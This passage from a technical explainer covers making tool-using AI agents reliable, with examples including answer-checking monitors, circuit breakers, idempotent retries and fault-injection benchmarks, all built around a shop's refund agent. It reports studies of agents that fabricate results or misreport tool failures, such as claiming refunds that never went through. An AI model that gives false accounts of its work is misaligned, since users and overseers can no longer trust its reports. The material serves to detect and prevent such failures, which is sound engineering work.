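| S1: Grounding | Code | Rejects the answer if none of its main values appears in any tool output |
| S2: Surface | Code | Asks the agent to restate its result if the answer contains no value to check |
| S3: Recompute | Code | Recalculates sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows and rejects a mismatch |
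| S4: Drift | Model | Rejects an answer to a materially different question from the one asked |

S3 runs before S1 can reject anything, because a correctly calculated total may not appear in any tool output. A rejection comes with advice, and the agent can revise its answer once. This second chance matters because the checks are sometimes wrong. An early version, which only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, rejected 118 answers, of which 39 were correct and 46 were wrong.

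Kaynar and colleagues compared the agents' results without the Monitor, with all four stages, and with S4 switched off:

| Setup | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, partial data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 38.3% |
| Full Monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% | 32.1% |
| Without S4 | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% | 40.7% |

The full Monitor raised correct answers by 10.7 points and cut fabrication by more than a third. Fabrication fell for every agent. Correct answers rose most for the two older Llama models, from 19 to 39 percent and from 33 to 55 percent, while Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 5.7 points. Some of the Llama models' gain may come from a stronger model's advice during the task, and the published comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of checking the final answer. Supervision also added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, compared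 with about 11 steps by the agent. S3 misread some tasks and rejected correct answers, so a corrected version might do better.

The Monitor helped least with partial data, the fault that causes the most fabrication. In the run where the agent reported $32,000 in revenue instead of $48,750, the tool had returned half of the rows without an error, so the step-by-step supervision would never start. S3 would add up the rows the agent received and get $32,000, which matches the answer. S4 would confirm that the answer addresses the right question. The Monitor never intervened in 224 of 324 runs with partial data (69 percent).

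All four stages work from the task and the tool outputs, and none checks the database. So the refund report would also pass, because 40 responses without an error support a count of 40. To catch either mistake, the Monitor would need a number from outside the run, such as the database's row count or the payments company's total for the night. Kaynar and colleagues didn't test a stage that uses such a number.

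## Circuit breakers and what they must count as failure

The shop can reconcile its 40 claimed refunds with the payments company's records, but by then the agent has sent 12 requests to a service that was down. A circuit breaker acts during the run. It sits between the agent and a service, counts failed calls, blocks further calls after too many failures, and later tests whether the service has recovered.

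### Closed, open and half-open

The name "circuit breaker" comes from the electrical device that cuts the current when a circuit draws too much. Michael Nygard's *Release It!* (2007), a book on keeping software running in production, popularized the software version. Fowler (2014) credits Nygard and adds working code in *Circuit Breaker*.

Both were concerned with failures that spread. A program that waits for an unresponsive service ties up memory and connections, and if enough calls are waiting, the program fails too. An agent that handles one order at a time rarely has that problem. A circuit breaker helps such an agent mainly by reducing the number of refund attempts with an uncertain outcome and by giving it a clear signal that the service is down.

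| State | What happens to a call | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | It goes through | Too many failures open the breaker |
| Open | The breaker refuses it at once | After a set time, the cool-down, the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | One trial call, the probe, goes through | Success closes the breaker, and failure reopens it |

In pseudocode, for an agent that makes one call at a time:

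```
state = CLOSED
failures = 0

function call_tool(request):
    if state == OPEN:
        if now() - opened_at < COOL_DOWN:
            return error("Not attempted: service unavailable")
        state = HALF_OPEN                # this call is the probe

    result = send(request)               # may be a timeout

    if service_failed(result):
        failures = failures + 1
        if state == HALF_OPEN or failures >= THRESHOLD:
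            state = OPEN
            opened_at = now()
        return error("Not confirmed")

    state = CLOSED
    failures = 0
    return result
```

If the agent makes calls in parallel, the half-open breaker must also refuse every call except the probe. Some breakers, such as the one in Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, close only after several successful calls and reopen if a single one fails.

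The shop could probe without risking any money by looking up order 12, which certainly has a refund. But lookups can work while refunds fail, so the first refund after a successful lookup is still a test.

### Consecutive failures or a failure rate

The pseudocode opens the breaker after a set number of consecutive failures. Another common rule opens it when more than a certain share of recent calls fail. *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations*, from AWS's guidance for agents, gives an example of each: five consecutive timeouts, or an error rate above 50 percent within 60 seconds. It suggests waiting 30 seconds before the first probe.

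A consecutive rule rarely opens because of scattered errors. If each call fails independently with probability *p*, the average number of calls until *k* in a row fail is

(1 − *p*<sup>*k*</sup>) / ((1 − *p*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup>)

If 1 percent of calls fail independently, a circuit breaker that opens after three consecutive failures takes an average of about a million calls to open. But this rule is slow to respond to a partial outage. If half of all calls fail, the breaker takes an average of 14 calls to open, and if failures and successes alternate, it never opens. A rule based on the failure rate handles these cases better. Linkerd's *Making microservices more resilient with circuit breaking* (2017) describes a demonstration with partial failures in which changing the rule alone improved the success rate.

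The failure-rate rule also needs a minimum number of calls, because a rate based on a few calls can mislead. The shop's agent makes only six calls in 60 seconds, and an agent that made one a minute would reach a failure rate of 100 percent with its first failure. In a total outage like the shop's, the two rules open the breaker one call apart. The consecutive-failure rule opens it at call 15, after three failures in a row, and the failure-rate rule opens it at call 16, when the rate passes 50 percent.

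### A breaker that counts only exceptions

Fowler's example code counts only timeouts, and any call that returns a result resets the counter to zero. Fowler presents it as a simple illustration and notes that real breakers usually cover more kinds of error. With that code in the refund run, calls 13 to 24 would each return "ok", the counter would stay at zero, and the breaker would remain closed all night.

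Material written for agents has the same gap. A sample MCP client in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tries a call up to three times if it raises a connection, timeout or operating system error, and returns anything else as the result, even when `isError` is set to true. AWS's thresholds also cover only errors and timeouts.

*Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) describes a case from a commercial platform where agents write and test software. An agent made the same tool call 54 times in 11 minutes. Every call succeeded, so a breaker based on errors had nothing to count, and the loop continued until a person stopped the run. The platform now also stops an agent after four identical calls. This limit wouldn't have helped the shop, because its agent sends a different order number each time.

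Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) give the best available estimate of how many failures such a breaker would miss, in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. They used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from public MCP projects, and kept the 13,824 reported failures for which the model could tell how long the fault lasted. Of these, 71.2 percent were explicit errors, 9.7 percent were delays or missing responses, and 19.1 percent were wrong or malformed content, which a breaker that counted only errors and timeouts would miss. The true share of silent failures may well be higher, because people can't report failures they haven't noticed.

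The breaker therefore has to count failures after the harness has validated the result, and a missing receipt has to count as one. For the refund tool, the rules could be:

| Response to a refund call | Effect on the breaker |
|---|---|
| Timeout or refused connection | Counts as a failure |
| Error stating that the provider is unavailable | Counts as a failure |
| "ok" without a refund ID | Counts as a failure |
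| "ok" with a refund ID for another order | Counts as a failure |
| "ok" with a matching refund ID | Resets the count |
| Error stating that the order number is invalid | None |

The last row requires a third outcome that the pseudocode leaves out. If the protocol server rejects a badly formed order number, the call never reaches the provider, so it doesn't show whether the provider is up. Counting it as a failure would let three mistakes by the model shut off a working service, and counting it as a success would reset the counter in the middle of an outage.

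MCP makes this distinction hard to automate, because servers set the same error flag for an unavailable provider and an invalid input. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, deliberately caused 21 failures on ten public servers, using nonexistent tools, bad arguments and, in one case, missing credentials. None was an outage, so a breaker should not have counted any of them towards opening. Ten returned the error flag, eight were protocol errors, and three were apparent successes whose text described a failure. Software could not determine the specific cause of any of the 21 failures without reading the text.

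The server's developer can solve this by adding an error code for each cause. Otherwise, the shop has to write rules for the messages its particular server sends. Alternatively, a second breaker can go inside the protocol server, around the request to the payments company, where the code still has the original connection error.

### What an open breaker should return

When the breaker is open, the software still has to give the agent something in place of a result. Older advice often recommends a substitute. Fowler suggests that stale data may be good enough to display, or that a credit card authorisation could go into a queue. *Napkin Problem 11* gives the example of a website that treats every visitor as logged out when its store of login sessions is down and the breaker is open.

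That works on a website because a visitor who is suddenly logged out can see that something is wrong. An agent works only from the payload, so a breaker can correctly detect an outage and still cause a new silent failure by returning a default value. If the breaker on the shop's refund lookup returned an empty list by default, the agent would conclude that no order had been refunded and might pay customers twice.

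An open breaker should therefore return an explicit error. For order 16, the error could read "Refund for order 16 not attempted. Payments service unavailable. Next check at 02:03:20." This message is more definite than the one for call 13, where the refund may or may not have gone through. A blocked call never leaves the harness, so the agent can safely report that the refund didn't happen, and the harness can send it later. If the harness queues the refund, it must report it to the agent as "queued", not "refunded".

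Cached data can still be useful if its age is clear. tianpan.co's *The Agent Degraded-Mode Spec Is the Document You Didn't Write* proposes planning for each tool's failures in advance, in a short table that lists each type of failure, its severity and what the agent should do. A search index that is two hours old is fine for summarising documentation but useless for finding changes from the last hour. The post also recommends that the software around the tool add a `degraded` field to the response, so the user sees a warning even if the model doesn't mention the problem. This is practitioner advice without published measurements.

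### Marking a tool unavailable or removing it

The harness could also remove the refund tool from the model's list while the breaker is open, so that the model can't waste steps on calls that are certain to fail. Wati, a messaging software company, recommends either removing such tools or clearly marking them as unavailable.

For a short outage, marking a tool as unavailable is usually better than removing it from the tool list. The model learns which tool is down and when to expect the next check, so it can report the problem. If the tool disappears, the model has no explanation, and a client that caches the tool list may still omit the tool after the provider has recovered. Models have also called tools that were missing from the list. In an example from *ToolSandbox* (2024), GPT-3.5 had a tool for searching contacts but none for removing them, and it called a removal tool that didn't exist.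 GPT-3.5 is very old, so the example shows only that the error is possible.

Removal makes more sense when an operator has permanently withdrawn a tool. Neither option gives the agent another way to issue refunds, and recovery fell sharply in Kraishan's test when a tool stayed unavailable. No published experiment appears to compare the two options directly.

### The refund run with a breaker

Suppose the shop's harness has a breaker with a threshold of three failures and a 60-second cool-down, and that it counts a missing refund ID as a failure. The harness sends call 1 at second 0 and another call every 10 seconds. The provider is down from second 120 until second 240. While the breaker is open, the harness holds the remaining orders in a queue.

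| Second | What happens | Breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 0–110 | Orders 1 to 12 succeed | Closed |
| 120, 130, 140 | Orders 13, 14 and 15 fail | Opens at 140 |
| 200 | The probe, order 13 again, fails | Reopens |
| 240 | The provider recovers | Open |
| 260 | The next probe, order 13, succeeds | Closes |
| 270–530 | Orders 14 to 40 succeed | Closed |

Four attempts fail instead of 12, and all 40 customers get their money. The last refund goes out at second 530 instead of 390. The outage accounts for 120 of the extra 140 seconds, and the other 20 pass between the provider's recovery and the next probe.

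A shorter cool-down doesn't always help. With a 30-second cool-down, the probes would go out at seconds 170, 200, 230 and 260, so the run would finish no earlier and two more attempts would fail. With a 20-second cool-down, a probe would succeed at second 240 and the run would end at second 510, but seven attempts would fail.

If the queue doesn't wait, the breaker can leave more work undone than the outage would have. Suppose the agent moves to the next order every 10 seconds without retrying blocked ones. Orders 13 to 26 would not be refunded, including orders 25 and 26, which came up after the provider had recovered but before the next probe. The run would end at second 390 with 26 refunds issued, compared with 28 without a breaker. The agent would at least have explicit errors for the other 14 orders, and a second pass would complete those refunds by second 530.

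### Why retries need idempotency keys

The breaker run sends order 13 three times and orders 14 and 15 twice each. In the story, the four failed attempts paid nobody. If the provider had queued them and carried them out later, the shop would have issued four extra refunds and overpaid by $200. Repeating all 12 failed calls without a breaker could have cost $600, so the breaker reduces the risk of double payment but doesn't remove it.

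An idempotency key makes a refund safe to retry, provided the payments company supports it. The harness sends the same key with every attempt at one refund, and the company carries out only one request per key. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* says that an operation with side effects isn't safe to retry without this kind of protection. AWS's list of practices for agents, *Appendix A*, rates the risk of neglecting idempotent task execution as high and the risk of neglecting its advice on fallbacks and cutoffs as medium.

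*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested safer retries on two simulated tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. The agents used Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smallest models. One version retried after any error. The other checked whether the action had already taken effect, retried only if it hadn't, and sent an idempotency key. Each version ran 25 times on each task at each fault level.

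| Task and fault level | Runs with a duplicate, simple retry | Runs with a duplicate, check first |
|---|---|---|
| Account, low | 20% | 0% |
| Account, medium | 44% | 16% |
| Account, high | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% |

The experiment changed two things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the keys. A separate set of runs suggests that checking mattered more than retrying. Agents that checked but never retried duplicated an action in about 20 percent of runs, compared with 28 percent for those that checked and then retried. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance. At the high fault level, every run in which the agent checked first counted as successful, even though a fifth of them had duplicated an action. A test that measures only task completion can therefore miss this harm.

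It is odd that any duplicates remained, since a working key should prevent them. The paper doesn't explain this, but its formula for the key suggests one possibility:

*k* = hash(agent, action, payload, time bucket)

A time bucket is an interval such as one minute, and a retry that falls in a later interval gets a new key. With one-minute buckets, the three attempts to refund order 13, at seconds 120, 200 and 260, would each have a different key, and the payments company would treat them as three separate refunds. If the model writes any part of the payload, a reworded note would also change the key. The harness should create one key for each intended refund, store it before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry. The payments company must also remember the key for longer than the longest delay.

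Idempotency keys don't carry over between providers. If the agent responds to a timeout by switching to a second payments provider, that provider can't tell that the first may already have made the payment.

### One breaker for each tool, server or service

The shop's refund and lookup tools use the same protocol server and the same payments company. If each tool has its own breaker, a total outage has to cause three failures on each tool before both are blocked. A single breaker for the server would block lookups even when only refunds were failing, and the agent needs lookups to find out what happened to orders 13 to 15. It would also block an email tool if the server offered one.

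A circuit breaker should usually cover whatever fails as a unit. AWS recommends a cutoff for every external dependency, including those that have never caused an incident, and *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, keeps a separate breaker for each provider. But part of a single provider can fail while the rest works, as Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer, points out in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (2022). azads-org.pages.dev's *Circuit Breakers Are Not Enough* illustrates this with a database split alphabetically by customer name. If the section for A to H is overloaded, a breaker on the whole database also cuts off Jane and Tracy, whose sections work normally. In the shop's case, refunds to one bank might fail while refunds to all other banks go through.

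If 100 agents each keep their own breaker for the same tool, with a threshold of three, they make 300 failed attempts before all the breakers are open, and then 100 probes after every cool-down. A shared breaker could open after three failures, send one probe, and keep its state when an agent restarts. However, one agent with an expired password could then block the other 99, and all 100 might resume at the same moment. A shared breaker should therefore ignore failures specific to one caller and let traffic return gradually. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) proposes that agents share such health signals but leaves the coordination for future work.

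### Retry storms and false trips

Retries can turn a small outage into a large one. The Amazon Builders' Library describes a chain of five services, each of which tries a failing call three times. The tries multiply at every layer, so the database at the bottom receives 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, times its normal load. An agent adds another layer, because the model can repeat a call that the harness, the protocol server and the payments library have each already retried. With three tries at each of these four layers, a single refund can produce 81 requests.

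Amazon advises retrying at a single point in the chain. For the shop, that should be the harness, which has the order list and the idempotency keys. The harness should wait longer after each failure and add jitter, a random delay that keeps many clients from retrying at once. *ContinuityBench* (2026) reports a retry storm when many AI sessions simultaneously switched to the same backup model provider, which limited its traffic. During a long outage, even well-spaced retries achieve little. *ChromaFlow* (2026) notes that they use up an agent's budget without giving the model any new evidence.

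Amazon's Builders' Library warns that circuit breakers are hard to test and can add considerably to recovery time. It prefers a token bucket, which lets clients retry freely until they use up a fixed allowance, then limits the rate of further retries. AWS's software development kits have included one since 2016. Brooker's *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022) compares the token bucket with a breaker that blocks retries but never first attempts.

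Neither alternative would help the refund agent much. Calls 13 to 24 are first attempts, so all 12 would still go out during the outage. Token buckets address the load from many clients, but the shop needs to stop sending payments whose outcome it can't confirm. A full breaker is better for that.

A breaker can also open when nothing is wrong. Shaikh and colleagues' platform had one meant to stop an agent whose repairs were making no progress. It judged progress by the name of the failing test, which stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four bugs or none, so it stopped every repair in the third round. In one run, all six components had been working, but only three still were by the end. One of the other three needed only a single missing entry to pass.

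The shop's rule about receipts could fail in a similar way if the payments company renamed its `refund_id` field, because real refunds would then look like failures. The breaker would open after three refunds, every probe would appear to fail, and the remaining 25 customers would wait indefinitely. Without an idempotency key, each probe would also refund order 13 again. The harness should therefore alert a person whenever the breaker opens, and Fowler recommends that operators be able to trip or reset it by hand.

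### Engineering experience, with few experiments

No published experiment appears to have compared agents with and without circuit breakers on their tools. The case for using them is based on engineering experience, mostly with conventional services. AWS calls automatic cutoffs the most effective control against cascading failure but cites no trial to support this.

Bholani tested a router that switches to another tool when one fails and calls the model only if no route remains. In 19 scenarios, the router always reached the right outcome and made nine calls to the model, while an agent that used the model for every decision made 123. A fixed workflow failed silently in three scenarios. In one, it processed a refund but didn't notify the customer because email and text messaging had both failed. However, the tools and the model were simulated, every failure was visible, and Bholani describes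 the circuit breaker part of the design as untested.

Shaikh and colleagues offer more realistic evidence from 147 incidents on a platform in commercial use, although they diagnosed the incidents themselves, studied only one system, and left a controlled comparison for later. The incidents support the view that error counts miss important failures. In 12 cases, however, the platform's own safeguards blocked correct work, so the evidence does not support adding as many safeguards as possible. Nygard similarly warns, in the *Stability Patterns* chapter of the second edition of *Release It!*, against assuming that a system with more of these patterns is better.

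### When to stop or hand over to a person

Circuit breakers are designed for services that recover by themselves, but many failures need a repair. Of the failures in Iannillo and colleagues' profile, 91.3 percent lasted until someone fixed them, and fewer than 1 percent were brief faults that cleared without help. Bug reports overrepresent lasting faults, because people seldom report a problem that has already gone away. Still, every probe will fail after a password expires or an interface changes, so the harness needs a limit on how long it waits.

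For critical tools, AWS recommends falling back first to a second tool, then to a reduced service, and finally to a person. It suggests storing this order in the tool registry rather than in each agent's code. How many fallbacks to try depends on the task. A weather lookup can move to another source, but a payment with an unknown outcome should go straight to a person, since a second provider might repeat it. An agent should also stop if later steps depend on the missing result. For example, the shop shouldn't email customers about refunds it hasn't confirmed.

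Suppose the payments company stays down all night and the harness stops after ten failed probes, about ten minutes after the breaker opened. The harness's record would then be enough to report 12 refunds issued ($600), three unconfirmed ($150) and 25 not attempted ($1,250). In the morning, someone would have to look up only orders 13 to 15, and could release the 25 unattempted refunds as soon as the service was back.

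## Testing agents with deliberately broken tools

The shop could have discovered its missing refunds before paying out any real money by testing its agent with a fake payments provider that fails on command. In one test run, call 13 would return "ok" without issuing a refund. Engineers call this fault injection, or chaos engineering when they do it to whole systems, sometimes live ones. Tests of an agent need to check more than whether the program keeps running, because the shop's agent ran normally throughout the outage.

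### A table of tools and faults

A test plan can start as a table of the agent's tools against types of fault. For the shop's two payment tools, it could look like this:

| Fault | `issue_refund` | `find_refunds` |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | "Provider unavailable", no refund | "Provider unavailable" |
| Timeout | No answer, but the refund goes through | No answer |
| Missing content | "ok", no refund and no ID | An empty list |
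| Partial content | "ok", but a refund of $25 instead of $50 | The first 25 of 28 refunds |
| Wrong content | "ok", no refund, and another order's ID | A list from the night before |

Many developers would write tests for only the first two rows. An agent can pass both and still fail the other three, where every response has a success status. Partial data led to more fabrication than any other fault in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, so a test plan without those three rows omits the most dangerous cases.

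Each of the ten combinations needs a version with a transient fault, which clears after a call or two, and one with a permanent fault. The transient version tests whether the agent retries safely, and the permanent one tests whether it finds another route or stops. Each task also needs a clean run, with no fault, to measure how often the agent goes wrong when its tools work. That makes 21 versions of each task, or 420 runs for 20 different order lists.

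The fake provider should keep its own ledger of refunds, hidden from the agent, so that the tester knows which refunds went through. In the timeout test, the ledger contains a refund that the agent never saw confirmed, so the agent makes a mistake if it reports the refund as failed or issues it again.

Some tests should also include another way to get the information, such as the provider's daily statement, and others should remove it. If an alternative always exists, the tests reward persistence and never check whether the agent knows when to stop.

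### Making sure the right thing breaks

Software placed between the harness and the protocol server lets a tester choose exactly what the agent receives, but it bypasses the server's own code, including any `catch` block that turns a refused connection into an empty list. To find that kind of mistake, the shop has to run its real protocol server against the fake provider and make that provider fail.

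The planned fault also has to occur during the run. In 118 of the 2,100 runs that Kaynar and colleagues set up with a fault, the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. A tester who doesn't log this will count some runs as passes even though nothing broke. Before collecting data, Kraishan ran a self-test to check that clean runs had no faults, that each fault occurred exactly once and no earlier than planned, and that corrupting a value left the environment unchanged.

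### ReliabilityBench: random faults

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Code checked the final state, for example whether the right passenger had a confirmed booking. Gupta repeated each task, reworded the requests and injected faults into about 17.5 percent of the tool calls. The faults included timeouts, rate limits, partial responses, changed data formats and stale data.

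The 1,280 runs used two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion also has the model review its own failures. Rewording the requests lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9 to 88.1 percent. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a gap that could be due to chance.

Gupta also tested some faults separately, with 80 runs each:

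| Faults injected | Successful runs out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 |
| Partial responses only | 78 |
| A mixture | 77 |
| Rate limits only | 75 |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but they caused only two more failures than the mixture did. Partial responses look almost harmless here, perhaps because the score depends on the final state and not on what the agent told the user. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that the benchmark covers only two models and short tasks.

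Random injection also makes comparisons harder, because tasks with more calls tend to have more faults. At a fault rate of 17.5 percent per call, a task with two calls has a 32 percent chance of at least one fault, and a task with five calls has a 62 percent chance.

### ToolMaze: faults at fixed points

In the ToolMaze benchmark, Zhu and colleagues fix in advance which step fails and what the tool returns, so every model gets the same bad response. The 400 tasks come in four shapes, with 100 of each:

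- a single chain of calls with no alternatives
- a chain in which one tool, or a few steps, can replace another tool
- a chain in which one group of steps can replace another group
- a task with several replaceable parts

Each task runs once without faults and once with each of four kinds of fault (explicit or implicit, and transient or permanent), which gives 2,000 test cases. When several tools could do the same step, the fault affects whichever one the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by a lucky choice. The other tools keep working.

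Zhu and colleagues measure the recovery rate only among runs that met the fault. They also calculate a recovery cost for each of these runs. For a successful run it is

1 − *c*\* / *c*

where *c*\* is the smallest number of calls that could finish the task after the fault and *c* is the number the agent made. An agent that needed two calls and made four has a cost of 0.5. A failed run has a cost of 1.

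Besides the 37-point gap in recovery between explicit and implicit faults, they found that across six open-weight models, each tenfold increase in size came with 17.9 points more success on working tools but only 4.9 points more recovery. Six models from several companies are a weak basis for a trend, but the result is a reason to keep testing after switching to a larger model.

Adding a warning to the prompt that tools might fail also raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's average success rate under faults from 26.4 to 46.3 percent, so developers should test with the exact prompt the deployed agent will use.

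ToolMaze's implicit faults include physically impossible values, missing fields and contradictory dates, which a careful model could notice. Last night's refund list would look normal, so the shop's own tests need to include faults that are harder to notice.

### Grading the final report

Neither benchmark's success score distinguishes fabrication from honest failure. In ToolMaze, an agent that honestly stops when another route was available gets the same failing score as one that invents an answer.

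This can hide the difference that matters most to a user, which is how often each model fabricates an answer. At the rates Kaynar and colleagues found, Claude Haiku 4.5 would give only 47 fewer correct answers than DeepSeek-V4 in 1,000 runs with faults, but 135 more fabricated ones.

A test therefore needs at least three outcomes: correct, fabricated and honestly reported failure. If the shop's agent reports each order on its own line, code can assign the outcomes by comparing the lines with the provider's ledger. A person or a judge model has to grade free-form answers.

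When two judges grade the same runs, some of their agreement is luck. Suppose each marks 80 percent of runs as correct and 20 percent as fabricated, at random. They will agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, of the runs. Kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of runs on which the judges agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. If these two judges agreed on 84 percent of runs, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Agreement no better than chance would give a kappa of 0.

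Kaynar and colleagues had two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade 216 runs in two ways:

| What the judges labelled | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Type of behaviour, such as a retry loop, drift or fabrication | 67% | 0.58 |
| Outcome: correct, fabricated or honest failure | 94% | 0.91 |

Labelling a run's behaviour takes more judgement than grading its outcome, which mostly means comparing an answer with a known correct one. A single run can contain a retry loop, a change of goal and a fabrication, but the grader has to choose one label. Kraishan had similar trouble labelling how agents reacted to a fault. The kappa for agreement between a judge model and a person was only 0.47 with three labels, but 0.69 with two.

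High agreement between judges doesn't prove that their grades are right. Kaynar and colleagues used two Claude models as judges, which may make the same mistakes, and one of them, Haiku, was also one of the agents under test. A developer should grade a sample by hand and make sure it includes enough fabrications, since a random sample may contain very few.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose 100 independent runs with a fault produce no fabrications. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>. That chance falls to 5 percent when

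*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup> ≈ 0.03

At 95 percent confidence, the true rate could therefore still be about 3 percent. A handy approximation for *n* runs is 3/*n*:

| Independent runs without a fabrication | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether 3 percent is acceptable depends on how many runs encounter a fault. If the shop has an outage one night in 60, it would get a false report once every five or six years. A company running 1,000 such agents would get about 180 false reports a year.

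Repeated runs of one task count for less, because an agent that handles a task well once will probably do so again. If each task runs *m* times, *n* runs are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones, where *ρ* measures how alike runs of the same task are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different tasks) to 1 (identical). Take 100 runs made up of ten tasks repeated ten times. If *ρ* is 0.5, they are worth about 18 independent runs, and the upper limit rises from 3 to about 15 percent. If *ρ* is 1, they are worth only ten, and the limit is 26 percent.

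In Kraishan's data, agents noticed a corrupted value in 58.8 percent of 374 trials, but the trials came from only 24 tasks. The 95 percent interval, adjusted for repeated trials on the same task, runs from 45.7 to 71.2 percent, about as wide as 57 independent trials would give. New tasks are usually a better use of a test budget than more repeats.

Comparing two versions of an agent takes even more runs. A developer needs about 430 independent runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fix that cuts the fabrication rate from 10 to 5 percent.

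### Software for injecting faults

Developers can use agent-chaos, an open-source toolkit, instead of writing all of this themselves. As tianpan.co (2026) describes it, the developer defines a baseline scenario with the expected tool calls, then adds variants that break a chosen tool, cause a failure after a set number of calls or cause failures at random. The shop still has to supply the ledger and decide what counts as a correct report. The similarly named AgentChaos instead injects faults into an agent's calls to its language model.

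The testing kit in Strands Agents includes fault injection. Some faults cancel a tool call and return an error, while others let the tool run and then shorten, remove or garble fields in the response. The kit can generate every combination of task and fault, along with a clean version of each task, and one of its scores measures how clearly the agent tells the user about failures. Neither kind of fault reproduces call 13, because the first gives the agent an error and the second lets the refund go through. To test that case, the shop still needs a fake provider that returns "ok" and does nothing.

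A testing tool's built-in scores need checking against the agent's job. AgentBreak, which injects faults between an agent and its services, adds 5 points for a successful retry and subtracts 12 if the agent gives up after one failure. An agent that couldn't tell whether a refund had gone through, and so stopped and asked a person to check, would lose points even though it did the right thing.

### Testing the breaker and the audit trail

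The same fake provider can test the shop's safeguards. Suppose it fails from second 120 to second 240 on a simulated clock, and the breaker has the three-failure threshold and 60-second cool-down described earlier. The provider's log should then contain 44 requests: 40 successful refunds, three failures that opened the breaker, and one failed probe.

The shop should run this test once with explicit errors and once with "ok" responses that lack a refund ID. A breaker that counts only exceptions will pass the first run. It will never open in the second, and the log will show 40 requests but only 28 refunds. The shop should also send three invalid order numbers in a row to check that they don't open the breaker.

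To test the audit trail, the shop can switch the breaker off and have the provider answer calls 13 to 24 with a bare "ok". The reconciliation should flag exactly those 12 orders. In another run, the provider issues the refunds but leaves out the receipts, and the reconciliation should show that all the customers were paid. A run with no faults should raise no alarm.

If the model reports the failures honestly, these runs can't show whether the audit trail exposes false claims. To test that, the tester can replace the agent's closing message with a prewritten claim of 40 refunds. For a similar purpose, Strands Agents has a fault that adds a confident claim of success to the model's final response.

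Such tests can find problems in the safeguards. *Does the execution layer actually hold?*, a small open-source project, tests a service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions for agents. It reports six problems in 13 scenarios. One of the two it rates most serious is an idempotency key calculated from the request's contents, which can change between attempts.

Injected faults should also end automatically. Bernstein, software for managing coding agents, puts an expiry time on its simulated rate limits and full disks, so a forgotten experiment can't keep the system degraded.

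### What simulated faults cannot show

Fault injection measures how often an agent reports falsely after a given fault, but not how often that fault occurs. A fabrication rate from a test therefore isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use. The agent's operator would also need its own incident records to estimate that rate.

A fake provider also behaves the way its developer expects the real one to behave. If the real company queues refunds during an outage and the fake one rejects them, the agent can pass every test and still refund customers twice. The shop can check some of these assumptions in the payments company's test environment, if it has one, but that environment may not reproduce an outage.

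Real outages are more complicated than most tests. Kraishan injected one fault per run, and the tools then worked again. Zhu and colleagues left failures that spread between services for future work. In a real incident, refunds, lookups and the provider's status page might all fail together, recover briefly and fail again. Testers can combine faults to imitate this, but only in ways they think of. If the harness keeps the responses it received during real incidents, with customer details removed, the shop can replay them as new tests that cover combinations the testers missed.
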